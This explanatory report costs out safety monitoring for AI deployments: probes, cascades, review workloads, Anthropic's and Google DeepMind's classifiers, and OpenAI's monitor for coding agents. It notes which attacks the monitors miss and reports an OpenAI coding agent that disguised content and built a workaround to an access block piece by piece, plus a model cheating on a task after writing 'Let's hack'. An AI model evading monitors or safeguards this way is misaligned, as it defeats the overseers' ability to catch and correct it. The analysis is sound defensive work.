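# The cost and ease of installing safety monitoring and audit tools on AI deployments

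## What has to be installed, and what does each part cost?

Safety monitoring and audit tools for artificial intelligence are programs that watch AI systems in use, record what the systems do, and test how they behave. Operators of ordinary software have monitored their servers for decades, but AI systems need further tools because the same input can produce different outputs on different days, and because tests before release cover only a small part of what users later ask for. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes workshops where practitioners warned that organisations may avoid monitoring because of its price, and called for "making monitoring cheap enough to be practical".

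A deployment is one AI model put to one use, with its prompts, tools, data and users. The developer trains the model, and the deployer puts it to use, often by sending requests to the developer's servers. An agent is an AI system that works in many steps and acts through tools such as a browser, a shell or a database.

Suppose a bank uses an agent to open accounts for new customers. The agent runs 10,000 times a day, and each run takes 30 steps. Each step adds 2,000 tokens to the transcript, so a finished transcript has 60,000. Tokens are words or pieces of words, the units that language models read and write and that providers charge for. These figures are invented, and the transcript is on the long side for customer service. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) measured three models on a customer-service benchmark. In the retail tasks, the model that used the most tokens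 took 27.6 turns and 89,200 tokens per task. That count covers everything the model consumed, so the transcripts themselves were probably much shorter.

### One request, from the applicant to the reply

An applicant uploads a passport scan on the bank's website. The request goes to the application, which is the bank's own code. The application adds the agent's standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends everything to the model server, the machines that run the model. The model returns either text or a tool call, such as an instruction to look the applicant up in a sanctions list. The application carries out the call, adds the result to the transcript and sends it all back to the model. After thirty rounds, the applicant reads that the account is open or that a clerk will phone.

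A monitor is a program or model that reads a deployment's activity and flags or stops what looks unsafe. It can run at the model server, where it can read the text going in and out, and a probe (a small classifier) can also read the model's internal values. It can also run in the application and follow the whole run, or directly in front of a tool, where it can block an action such as opening an account until a check has passed. Operators can also chain monitors in a cascade, so that a cheap one reads everything and passes only doubtful cases to a more expensive one.

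An audit hook is a fixed point in a system where an outside tool can record or check what passes through. At the bank, the obvious places for hooks are between the application and the model server, and between the application and each tool. Recording at these points produces a trace, which is an ordered record of one run, made up of timed steps called spans. CNCF, a foundation that looks after open-source infrastructure software, recommends logging every tool call to a record that nobody can alter, with passwords and personal data removed first.

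What a recorder captures depends on where it is installed. According to *AgentSight* (2025), recorders inside the application capture prompts and tool calls but miss what happens in other processes, while recorders in the operating system capture those actions but not what the agent was trying to do. Suppose one of the bank's tools starts a script that copies passport scans to another machine. The application's log would show only an innocent-looking tool call, and the operating system's log would show the copying but not whether anyone had asked for it.

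An evaluation harness is software that runs a model through a set of test tasks, separate from live traffic, and scores the results. For the bank, it would simulate the applicant, use a dummy database instead of the real one, and run before launch and after each change.

### Why a healthy server can hide a failing agent

Ordinary performance monitoring tracks processor load, memory, network delay and the share of calls that succeed (*Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework*, 2026). The usual tools count a call as successful if the server returns the status code "200 OK" within the time limit, whatever the reply contains (*FailureAtlas*, 2026). An onboarding agent that skips the sanctions check still returns that code at every step, and its response times improve because it does less work.

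Rao and colleagues distinguish operational monitoring, which checks whether the service keeps running, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system still works as intended. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a case where only the first worked well. Wu runs a personal-assistant agent with 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated checks. In one incident, a logging bug saved an error page where the agent expected news. The model turned the error text into an industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site that hosts AI models). The user received it as a routine digest, and no test failed. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents, which went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days. A person reading the output caught about 70% of the silent failures.

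The study includes only incidents that the automated indicators missed, so it cannot be used to estimate what share of all failures such checks catch. It also covers only one system, judged by the people who run it. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) provides a cleaner rate from a controlled experiment that planted wrong but well-formed outputs. Systems without a verifying step passed on a silent failure 13.2% to 17.6% of the time. Adding a verifier reduced this to zero, though only for the kinds of fault tested.

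A harness can have the same blind spot if it scores only the outcome. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a test in which an airline customer asks an agent to cancel two clashing bookings. The agent cancels them, the database ends in the correct state, and the benchmark awards full marks. But the agent never checked the bookings again to confirm the cancellations, which matters when a tool can fail without an error message. It also told the customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense", which broke a rule against subjective comments, though few banks would worry about that breach. Cao and colleagues found that 27% to 78% of the successes their benchmark reported, depending on model and domain, involved at least one breach of procedure. Their test is strict, and a language model did most of the judging, so the range is better read as a warning about outcome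 scores than as a rate of dangerous behaviour.

### The five costs

Catching such failures requires reading the content of finished transcripts, and the bank produces 600 million tokens of them a day. Reading them is one of five costs.

Building the tool is a fixed cost, paid once no matter how many deployments use it. The payer is usually a developer, a software vendor or a research group that gives the code away. Test sets are also a fixed cost. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used a model to look for faulty tasks in well-known benchmarks. This cost about $0.60 per task, or $200 to $400 for a benchmark of 500 tasks, and everyone who later uses the corrected benchmark benefits.

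Fitting the tool to a deployment is a marginal cost that recurs with each new deployment, and the deployer normally bears it. Part of the work is technical. The tool of Sharma and colleagues needs only a light adapter to read another trace format, and with a shared log format it would not need one. The larger part is deciding what counts as wrong. Their tool extracted 68 rules about output and 36 about the order of steps from the airline agent's instructions, and hardly any of these would suit a bank. A participant in the workshops of Rao and colleagues complained that each use case has its own way of computing metrics, so nobody can build a simple common platform. Sharma and colleagues use a model to extract the rules, which saves labour, but someone at the bank would still have to check that they are the right rules.

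Running the monitor adds a cost to every request, which the developer pays if the monitor runs on the model server and the deployer pays if it runs in the application. Engineers often express the extra computing as overhead, a percentage of what the deployment uses without the monitor. Claude Opus 4.7, a large commercial model, had a list price of $5 per million tokens read. At that price, reading every finished transcript once would cost the bank $0.30 per run, $3,000 a day and about $1.1 million a year, not including the charge for the text the monitor writes.

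Having the monitor read fewer actions reduces token use, but it also catches fewer unsafe runs. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), a monitor that examined every action used 47,800 tokens per run and caught 81.5% of unsafe runs. With a tuned filter that called the monitor only for suspicious actions, the figures fell to 14,600 tokens and 72.8%. The false positive rate, the share of harmless runs flagged, also fell, from 11.8% to 5.9%. The test included only 68 harmless runs, so this was a drop from eight false alarms to four, too few to give the exact rates much weight.

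Running the checks also takes time. *AgentForesight* (2026) reports that a rented model takes 25.77 seconds per call to check an agent's work so far and costs $2.97 per thousand calls. A small model run locally on an H200, a data-centre chip, takes 1.03 seconds per call. If the bank's agent had to wait for a check at each of its 30 steps, the rented model would add about 13 minutes to a run and the local one about half a minute. The local model has no charge per call, but someone has to buy or rent the chip.

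Reviewing flags is also a marginal cost, paid by whoever employs the reviewers: the deployer for its own agents, the developer for traffic on its servers, and an outside auditor for the sample it draws. Since misuse is rare, most flags are false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 5.9% would give the bank about 590 of them a day. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) reports that a trained person takes six to eight minutes to score a five-minute call. At seven minutes each, the bank's false alarms would take 69 hours a day to review, the work of almost nine people. At a hypothetical wage of $50 an hour, the reviews would cost about $3,400 a day, more than running the monitor.

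In practice, operators start with the number of runs they can review. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that this capacity sets the false positive rate they can tolerate. A single reviewer at the bank can check about 68 runs in an eight-hour day, so the monitor may flag at most 0.7% of harmless runs. Some monitors cannot achieve a rate that low. If a monitor gives its highest score to 3% of harmless runs, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least that 3%.

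Large developers leave most of the review to models. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites figures published by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, on its internal agents. Monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them after automatic filtering and summarising. At seven minutes each, reading all 100,000 would occupy some 290 people full time. Developers rely on models because they are much cheaper. The study of voice agents gives a rough internal estimate of about 35 person-hours for three raters to review 100 calls, compared with a few dollars for model judges. Most teams have automated far less of their review. In the survey behind *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 74% relied on human checking and 52% used a model as judge, many of them alongside people.

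Buyers most easily forget the cost of keeping the tool working. This cost recurs for each deployment whenever the model, the instructions or a tool changes. The deployer usually pays it, while the tool's maker maintains the parts that all users share. Monitors also break without anyone noticing. Wu found 67 checks that had done nothing for months because they were executing empty strings. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), the sequel to Wu's study, describes a monitor that was built to catch silent failures but had ten of its own during development. In one, the mode meant to enforce the monitor's verdicts was connected but had no effect.

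None of these ways of splitting the cost is settled. Rao and colleagues list "who monitors?" as an open question, and one of their participants said that customers have no incentive to pay for monitoring as an extra feature unless they already want it.

### Which cost dominates

The five costs add up as follows:

total cost = F + D × (installation + upkeep) + R × (running + review)

F is the cost of building the tool, D is the number of deployments, and R is the number of requests in the first year. Installation and upkeep are costs per deployment, while running and review are costs per request. For an agent, one request means one complete run.

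Suppose a tool costs $2 million to build. Installing it costs $10,000 per deployment, and maintaining it costs $5,000 per deployment each year. Running it and reviewing its results together cost one cent per short request. A lab builds the tool for its one model, which answers a billion requests a year. A firm gets the finished tool for free and installs it on fifty small agents, each of which handles 200 requests a day. The bank also gets it for free, but each of its long transcripts costs $0.30 to read and, at the false positive rate and wage above, $0.34 to review. All the amounts in the table are illustrative.

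| First-year cost | Laboratory, one model | Firm, fifty small agents | Bank, one large agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building (F) | $2,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| D × (installation + upkeep) | $15,000 | $750,000 | $15,000 |
| R × (running + review) | $10,000,000 | $36,500 | $2,350,000 |

The laboratory spends most of its money on requests, so a monitor that halves the cost of each request saves it $5 million, while the same improvement would save the firm about $18,000. The firm spends its money mostly on installing and maintaining the tool fifty times, so it gains far more from a tool that takes a day to install than from one that is cheap to run. If the firm had needed to write its own tool, the $2 million cost of doing so would have outweighed all its other costs.

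The firm and the bank both handle 10,000 requests a day, so volume alone does not determine whether the per-deployment or per-request expense is larger. The break-even volume is the cost per deployment divided by the cost per request. At $15,000 per deployment and one cent per request, requests become the larger expense over a year once a deployment handles more than about 4,100 a day. At the bank's $0.64 per run, the threshold is 64 runs a day.

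## How can a monitor check every request for about one percent more compute?

A laboratory that answers a billion requests a year spends most of its monitoring budget on running the monitor, so making each check cheaper saves the most money. The simplest check, and the most expensive, is to have a second language model read each request and reply and judge whether they are harmful. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind study, that a second model about as capable as the first could double the cost of the service.

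Monitoring with a smaller model takes less compute, but the increase is still noticeable. The first version of Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic introduced in 2025 to guard its Claude models, increased compute by 23.7%. The January 2026 version adds about 1%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Most of the reduction comes from probes, which reuse numbers the model has already computed, and a cascade, which runs a more compute-intensive check only on the few exchanges that look suspicious.

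### How a linear probe works

A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through dozens of layers, each of which changes the numbers. Engineers call these internal values activations. They carry information about the text so far, including signs that it is harmful, and the model normally discards them once they have served their purpose. A linear probe takes a copy first. For each token, it multiplies every internal value by a weight and adds up the results:

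score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the a's are the internal values, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. A higher score means the text is more likely to be harmful. The weights come from training on conversations labeled harmful or harmless, and the model itself stays unchanged.

A single token's score is unreliable, because an innocent text can contain an alarming word. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore average the scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training, as described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the technical paper behind Anthropic's new system. Suppose one word in a pupil's chemistry homework scores +8 and the 15 tokens before it score −2 each. The average is about −1.4, so the probe does not flag the passage. If 16 tokens in a row score +2, the average is +2, and the probe flags the passage even though no single word stands out. In live use,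 the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

Finally, the system compares the smoothed score with a threshold. If the score is higher, the system stops the reply or sends the exchange to another check. To choose the threshold, engineers run the probe on ordinary conversations and pick a level that few of their scores exceed. For their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and allowed the classifiers to flag 0.1% of it.

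Each conversation used to train such a probe has a single label, but the probe must score every token as the model writes its reply. If two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards rating that paragraph as equally likely to be harmful or harmless. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting each token's error by the exponential of its smoothed score. With their settings, a token that scores +3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3 in the same conversation. The harmless opening of a harmful conversation therefore hardly affects training, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation is penalized heavily. Probes trained without the weighting and the smoothing let more attacks through.

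A probe takes very little computation. For one that uses every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues count 46 layers with 4,096 values each. One multiplication and one addition per value makes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, at roughly two per parameter, which is some 21,000 times as many as the probe. Gemma itself needs about 54 billion by the same rule, so the probe adds less than a thousandth of a percent to the model's computation.

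A probe can also be accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested one on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people had tried to get harmful answers. The probe used every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against it, which was better than the smaller of two separate classifiers and almost as good as the larger. But it also flagged more harmless scientific questions, so Anthropic does not let it refuse requests on its own.

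### What a cascade costs

Let c₁ be the cost of the cheap check in a cascade, c₂ the cost of the expensive one and e the escalation rate, the share of traffic that the cheap monitor passes on. With N exchanges, the cheap monitor costs N × c₁. The expensive monitor reads e × N of the exchanges and costs e × N × c₂. Dividing the total by N gives:

cost per exchange = c₁ + e × c₂

This is less than c₂, the compute needed to run the more compute-intensive monitor on every request, as long as c₁ is smaller than (1 − e) × c₂.

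Before Anthropic introduced probes into its system, it tried a cascade of two language models. The first model used about a third as much compute per request as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If the second model uses 1 unit of compute per request, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. The first model accounts for 0.33 of this, or about 77%, because it checks every request.

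At that point, replacing the first-stage model with a probe would have saved about 77% of the monitor's compute, because a probe uses almost none. Eliminating the second-stage model's compute entirely would have saved only 23%, and halving the escalation rate would have saved about 12%.

Anthropic's probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic. With c₁ close to zero, the cascade's compute is 0.055 × 1, about an eighth of the 0.43 for the cascade of two models. With a probe as the first stage, compute is proportional to the escalation rate, so escalating half as much traffic takes half as much compute.

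Users see refusals but not escalations, so the probe can raise many false alarms without annoying anyone. It escalates 5.5% of exchanges, but the system refuses only 0.05% of all traffic, or about one escalated exchange in 110. But an attack that the probe misses never reaches the more compute-intensive classifier. If the probe escalates 95% of attacks and the classifier recognises 90% of those, the cascade stops 85.5% of attacks, and improving the classifier cannot raise that above 95%. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of the first-stage model in their earlier cascade low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from their internal attack tests.

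The final system scores each exchange the probe escalates with a weighted average, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. This works better than either alone because their mistakes overlap less than those of two classifiers that both read text. Cunningham and colleagues tuned the weights in their comparison on the same data they used for the test, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but equal weights did almost as well.

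Engineers can build a cascade into the probe itself. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe that first computes the usual weighted sum. If the result is unclear, the probe adds terms that multiply internal values with each other, and it stops as soon as the verdict is clear. This saves little compute compared with what a language model uses. A more accurate probe would be more valuable, because it could escalate fewer requests.

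### How Anthropic got from 24% to 1%

Constitutional Classifiers protect against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to give answers it has been trained to refuse. Anthropic is mainly concerned with jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers are named after a "constitution", a plain-language list of rules about what is allowed, which a model uses to generate their training examples. The first version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic reports that it also used 23.7% more compute and caused Claude to refuse 0.38% more harmless requests.

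That version had one classifier for requests and another for replies. Attackers found ways to make a request and its reply each look harmless on its own. Anthropic replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. This was harder to fool but used 50% more compute, because a larger model now had to read the replies. The cascade of two models then reduced the compute by a factor of 5.4, and the system with the probe reduced it to about a fortieth of what the exchange classifier used.

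Cunningham and colleagues give these figures for the four systems:

| System | Computing cost, last generation = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Refusals in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation, separate classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two models | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

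The fall from 150 to 3.5 is a factor of about 43, and the cascade and the probe account for only part of it. Replacing the old exchange classifier with one based on a newer model, running on better-optimised software, first cut compute by a factor of three. The cascade then cut it by a further factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the formula predicts from the rounded figures, and the probe by a factor of about 8. A firm that copies the design but already runs an efficient classifier should expect to save less than Anthropic did.

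The 1% figure also depends on which model the system guards. Anthropic calculates it for the traffic of Claude Opus 4.0, a large model. The more compute-intensive classifier uses the same amount of compute whichever model it guards, so it would add a larger percentage to a smaller model's compute. The 1% figure is consistent with the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is about 0.8%.

The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a December 2025 shadow deployment on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the system recorded its verdicts without acting on them. Anthropic compares this with the 0.38% of 2025, but the probe did not cause the drop. The last-generation system in the table, which Anthropic built to the earlier design, already refused only 0.073%, and the cascade without a probe refused slightly less than the final system. For a laboratory that handles a billion requests a year,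 0.05% is still 500,000 refusals, and most are probably mistakes, since few people ask about such weapons with bad intent.

### How much testing stands behind the safety claim

A monitor that uses little compute is useful only if attackers can't easily get past it. To test each system, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack it, a practice known as red-teaming. They had to find a single method that would extract detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

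The red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system with the probe and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. That is a rate of 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the last-generation system. Nobody found an attack on the system with the probe that worked on all eight questions. Four of the last-generation system's 13 vulnerabilities did work on all eight, and red-teamers needed 27 hours on average to find one of those.

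One vulnerability is too few to establish a rate. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and a system no better than the old one would have shown one or none about one time in nine by luck. The three newer systems together provide stronger evidence of improvement, with eight vulnerabilities where the old rate would give almost 19. The comparison is still rough because the systems guarded different Claude models and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards along the way. All three read requests and replies together, and this change is the most likely reason for the better protection, so the probe's clearest contribution is using less compute.

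The results also depend on who attacks. Nobody in the paid programme found an attack that worked against the two-model cascade on all eight questions. Experts outside the programme did find such attacks, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

### Google DeepMind's probes and the problem of long inputs

The probes of Kramár and colleagues look for requests for help with cyberattacks. This is hard because defenders and ordinary programmers ask about many of the same things as attackers. The probes check requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized Google model, but not its replies. They use a single layer in the middle of the model and were trained on only about 3,200 examples. Google has since put probes based on this work into live versions of Gemini.

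Kramár and colleagues compared the probes with prompted classifiers, which are ordinary language models instructed to judge the request. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. To compare accuracy, the researchers combined several error rates into one figure, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The probe they selected had an error of 2.64%. Among the prompted classifiers, Gemini 2.5 Flash had 2.04%, the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.21% and the smaller Flash-Lite 3.71%. The researchers write at one point that one of their probes beats all the language models, but in their results table Flash and Pro do better than every probe. The margins of error are wide, so the safest conclusion is that the selected probe is about as accurate as the language models.

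Combining the probe with Flash gave the best results. The cascade accepts the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to Flash. Anthropic's design instead sends everything above a single threshold to the classifier. Sending about 8% of requests to Flash produced a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although an appendix to the paper gives the share as about 3%. Sending more made the results worse, because the probe gets some cases right that Flash gets wrong. A cascade at least as accurate as Flash alone needed about a fiftieth of the compute.

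The main difficulty was the length of some inputs. Training probes on short requests takes little compute, but Gemini users can submit up to a million tokens, such as the complete code of several programs. Kramár and colleagues placed harmful requests inside such inputs and also tested harmless ones, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table shows how probes trained only on short inputs performed.

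| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average of all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe, highest-scoring tokens only | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Selected probe, highest average of 10 neighbouring tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
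| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe fails because it averages the scores of all tokens, and a harmful request of 50 tokens is only one part in 18,000 of a 900,000-token input, so it barely changes the average. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but hundreds of thousands of irrelevant tokens still dilute the signal. Taking only the highest score avoids this dilution, but a few of 900,000 harmless tokens will score high by chance. One version of the MultiMax probe flagged 82% of the long harmless inputs. The selected probe averages scores over 10 neighbouring tokens at a time and takes the highest average, which lets it detect a harmful passage without flagging a single odd word.

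Training on long inputs also works. It produced a slightly lower error, 2.38%, but made training cost 22 times as much because the internal values for such inputs do not fit in the chips' memory. For a team that tries hundreds of probes, improving the probe's design is cheaper than training on long inputs.

The selected probe remained weak in other situations. It missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns, compared with 14% for Flash. When a language model rewrote harmful requests as innocent-looking stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash 21%. These results cast some doubt on Anthropic's claim that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal values than its output. The claim may hold for Anthropic's probe, which uses all layers and has a classifier behind it. But Kramár and colleagues say their own techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

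### How probes compare with other cheap monitors

How much compute a probe saves depends on how often someone has to check its results. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations where a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The probes used the internal values of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and needed about a millionth as much compute as a language-model monitor. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model.

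When McKenzie and colleagues put a probe in front of a language model, the reduction in compute fell from a factor of a million to a factor of two or three. In one case, the cascade had to send 40% of conversations to the language model to match that model's accuracy. If the probe itself uses negligible compute, the cascade formula gives 0.4 × c₂, a reduction by a factor of two and a half. Anthropic gets a far larger reduction because its probe escalates only 5.5%. Its escalation rate is lower because requests about weapons of mass destruction are rare and distinctive, whereas "high-stakes" is a vague category that covers much everyday traffic.

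McKenzie and colleagues' probe also relied too much on single words. It flagged a harmless story about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the intended use to the training data noticeably improved the results.

*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) compared probes with guard models, which are separate language models trained to screen requests. It measured accuracy by F1 score, which combines the share of harmful requests caught with the share of flags that were correct. With Llama 3.2 3B as the monitored model, the best probe scored 84.5 on a set of toxic prompts, and a separate classifier scored 82.2. On a broader safety test, the best probe scored 88.6, and the best guard model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 88.9.

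The probes also added much less delay. The model took 26 milliseconds per request alone and 30 to 40 with a probe. With a guard model or separate classifier in front, it took 88 to 123. The largest guard model raised memory use from 6.5 to almost 23 gigabytes, while the probes added less than half a gigabyte.

An increase from 26 to 30 or 40 milliseconds is 12% to 52%, much more than Anthropic's 1%, but the two figures measure different things. Meyoyan and Del Corro used a small model and had it generate a single token, so the model did hardly any work besides running the probe. With replies of normal length, the percentage would be far lower. The most accurate probe scored 84.5 on the toxic prompts but added 52%, while the one that added 12% scored only 73.5. Accuracy also fell when the training and test data came from different datasets, with the best probe dropping to 72.9 on the toxic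 prompts.

A monitor can also run without graphics chips or access to the model's internals. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested older methods that count words and letter sequences and run on ordinary processors. On familiar kinds of jailbreak, the fastest scored 0.964 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.974 for a fine-tuned language model with 2 billion parameters. It took 3.4 milliseconds per request and cost about $0.17 per million requests, compared with $13.54 for the language model. The dollar figures are rough because the researchers timed the programs on one kind of machine and used the prices of another. Two of the researchers work for Trustwise, a company based in London.

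The word-counting methods did poorly on attacks from unfamiliar sources, and the fastest caught only 27%. The word-counting classifier in the cascade labelled 72% of these attacks as clearly harmless, so they never reached the more capable model behind it. That model received only a fifth of the traffic and caught 397 of the 2,307 attacks that the classifier alone would have missed. When the more capable model was used alone, it caught more than 97% of the unfamiliar attacks, although the test contained too few harmless prompts to show how many false alarms this would cause.

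A cascade that escalates only uncertain cases therefore depends on the first, lower-compute monitor giving uncertain scores to the requests it is likely to misjudge. Operators can partly guard against overconfidence by also sending a random sample of the requests it rates "clearly harmless" to the second, higher-compute monitor. Sampling 1% of traffic this way adds 0.01 × c₂ in compute and lets the operator see what the first monitor is missing.

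### Who can install a probe, and what it can find

A probe reads the model's internal values, which only the organisation running the model has. The bank with the account-opening agent sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back. If the model is closed, meaning the developer does not release its weights, the bank cannot install its own probe. It can use whatever monitoring the developer provides, run an open model on machines it controls, or build a cascade from monitors that read only text.

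The bank's $3,000 a day for reading every transcript would fall to about $1,300 with a cascade of two language models like Anthropic's earlier one, at 43% of the cost. With an open model and a probe that escalates 5.5% of runs, it would fall to about $165, plus the cost of running the model and of retraining the probe whenever the model changes. Both figures depend on the cheap monitor being as selective on account openings as Anthropic's are on questions about weapons, which nobody has tested.

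This is a large assumption, because the published results cover only a few narrow problems: weapons, cyberattacks, toxic language, jailbreaks and high-stakes conversations. The last of these, studied by McKenzie and colleagues, is the broadest. Each problem needed its own labelled examples, and someone had to decide in advance what to look for. For the bank, the worst failure may be an agent that skips the sanctions check. Every message in that run can be polite and harmless, so a monitor has to follow the whole run to notice the missing step.

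## What does it cost to monitor agents that work for hours?

A monitor that reads one message at a time can miss a forbidden act spread over several steps, as well as a skipped sanctions check. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a coding agent at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, that ran into an "Access is denied" error. The agent tried to disguise suspicious content and to build the code for getting around the block in small pieces, so that no single step looked obviously wrong. A monitor had to read the pieces together to see what the agent was building. The agent eventually switched to a permitted method.

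OpenAI paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), persistence helps such a model solve difficult problems but also gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The company added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

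### When the monitor reads

An operator can have the monitor read the transcript once at the end, reread it after each step while the agent carries on, or check each action before the agent may take it. The difference in price comes from rereading, because each step sends the whole transcript through the model again. The bank's agent reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the next and 60,000 at the thirtieth:

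2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 930,000 tokens

At $5 per million tokens, an agent run that processes 930,000 tokens costs $4.65. A monitor with the same price per token that reads the finished transcript once processes 60,000 tokens, about 6% as many, and costs $0.30. A monitor that rereads the transcript after every step processes as many tokens as the agent, which doubles the total cost.

Caching makes it cheaper for both the agent and the monitor to reread a transcript. The provider stores what the model computed for the start of the transcript and charges less when the next call begins with the same text. If stored tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the agent's 930,000 tokens (60,000 new and 870,000 repeated) cost as much as 147,000 tokens at the normal price, or $0.74. The monitor that rereads after every step saves just as much. The monitor that reads once has no repeated text, so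 it still costs $0.30, which is now 41% of the agent's bill instead of 6%.

The table compares the bank's options, leaving out the text the monitor writes and assuming the agent opens the account at step 29. The delays are based on times from *AgentForesight*, about one second per check for a small local model and 26 seconds for a rented one.

| When the monitor reads | Tokens per run | Cost without caching | Cost with caching | Delay for the applicant |
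|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once, after the run | 60,000 | $0.30 | $0.30 | None |
| After every fifth step | 210,000 | $1.05 | $0.38 | None |
| After every step | 930,000 | $4.65 | $0.74 | None |
| Before every action | 930,000 | $4.65 | $0.74 | Half a minute to 13 minutes |
| Only before the account opens | 58,000 | $0.29 | $0.29 | 1 to 26 seconds |

Checking an agent's work after it finishes a task delays nobody, but by then the agent may have opened an account for an applicant it should have refused. Checking after each step limits the damage to a step or two. To prevent the damage, the monitor has to hold each action until it has finished checking it, which makes applicants wait.

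For the bank, a single check before the account opens seems to be the best value. It costs no more than reading afterwards, and it comes before the step that is hardest to undo. But it would not stop an agent from copying passport scans to another machine at step 12. A coding agent has no obvious single point to check, since almost any command can delete or upload something. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an "auto-review" mode as a compromise, in which a second model checks only the tool calls that need elevated permissions, then blocks the risky ones or asks the user to confirm.

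When an agent works for hours, reading its transcript once at the end costs less relative to the agent's own bill. An agent that takes 300 steps of the same size reads about 90 million tokens in total, while its finished transcript has 600,000, less than 1% as many. With caching, one reading costs about 6% of the agent's bill. But the agent runs unmonitored until then, and the transcript may also be too long for the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. Agents then replace their earlier work with a summary, so a monitor that reads the transcript afterward may have only the agent's own account of what it did.

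### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that reviews its employees' coding agent sessions within 30 minutes after they end. The monitor is built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most powerful models at the time. It reads the messages, the tool calls and their results, and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. It then assigns each session a category and a severity. People see only the suspicious cases, and the more serious ones reach them within 30 minutes.

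Models often state their plans openly in their chain of thought. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gives the example of a model that writes "Let's hack" before it cheats on a task. The same publication notes that nobody can realistically check 10,000 lines of complex code by hand. If the bank's provider passes on only a summary of the reasoning, or none, the bank's monitor has less information than OpenAI's.

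Over five months, OpenAI's monitor read tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. Many came from employees deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. The moderate alerts averaged about seven a day, or at most one per 10,000 runs. If each took ten minutes to review, one person could check a day's alerts in a little over an hour.

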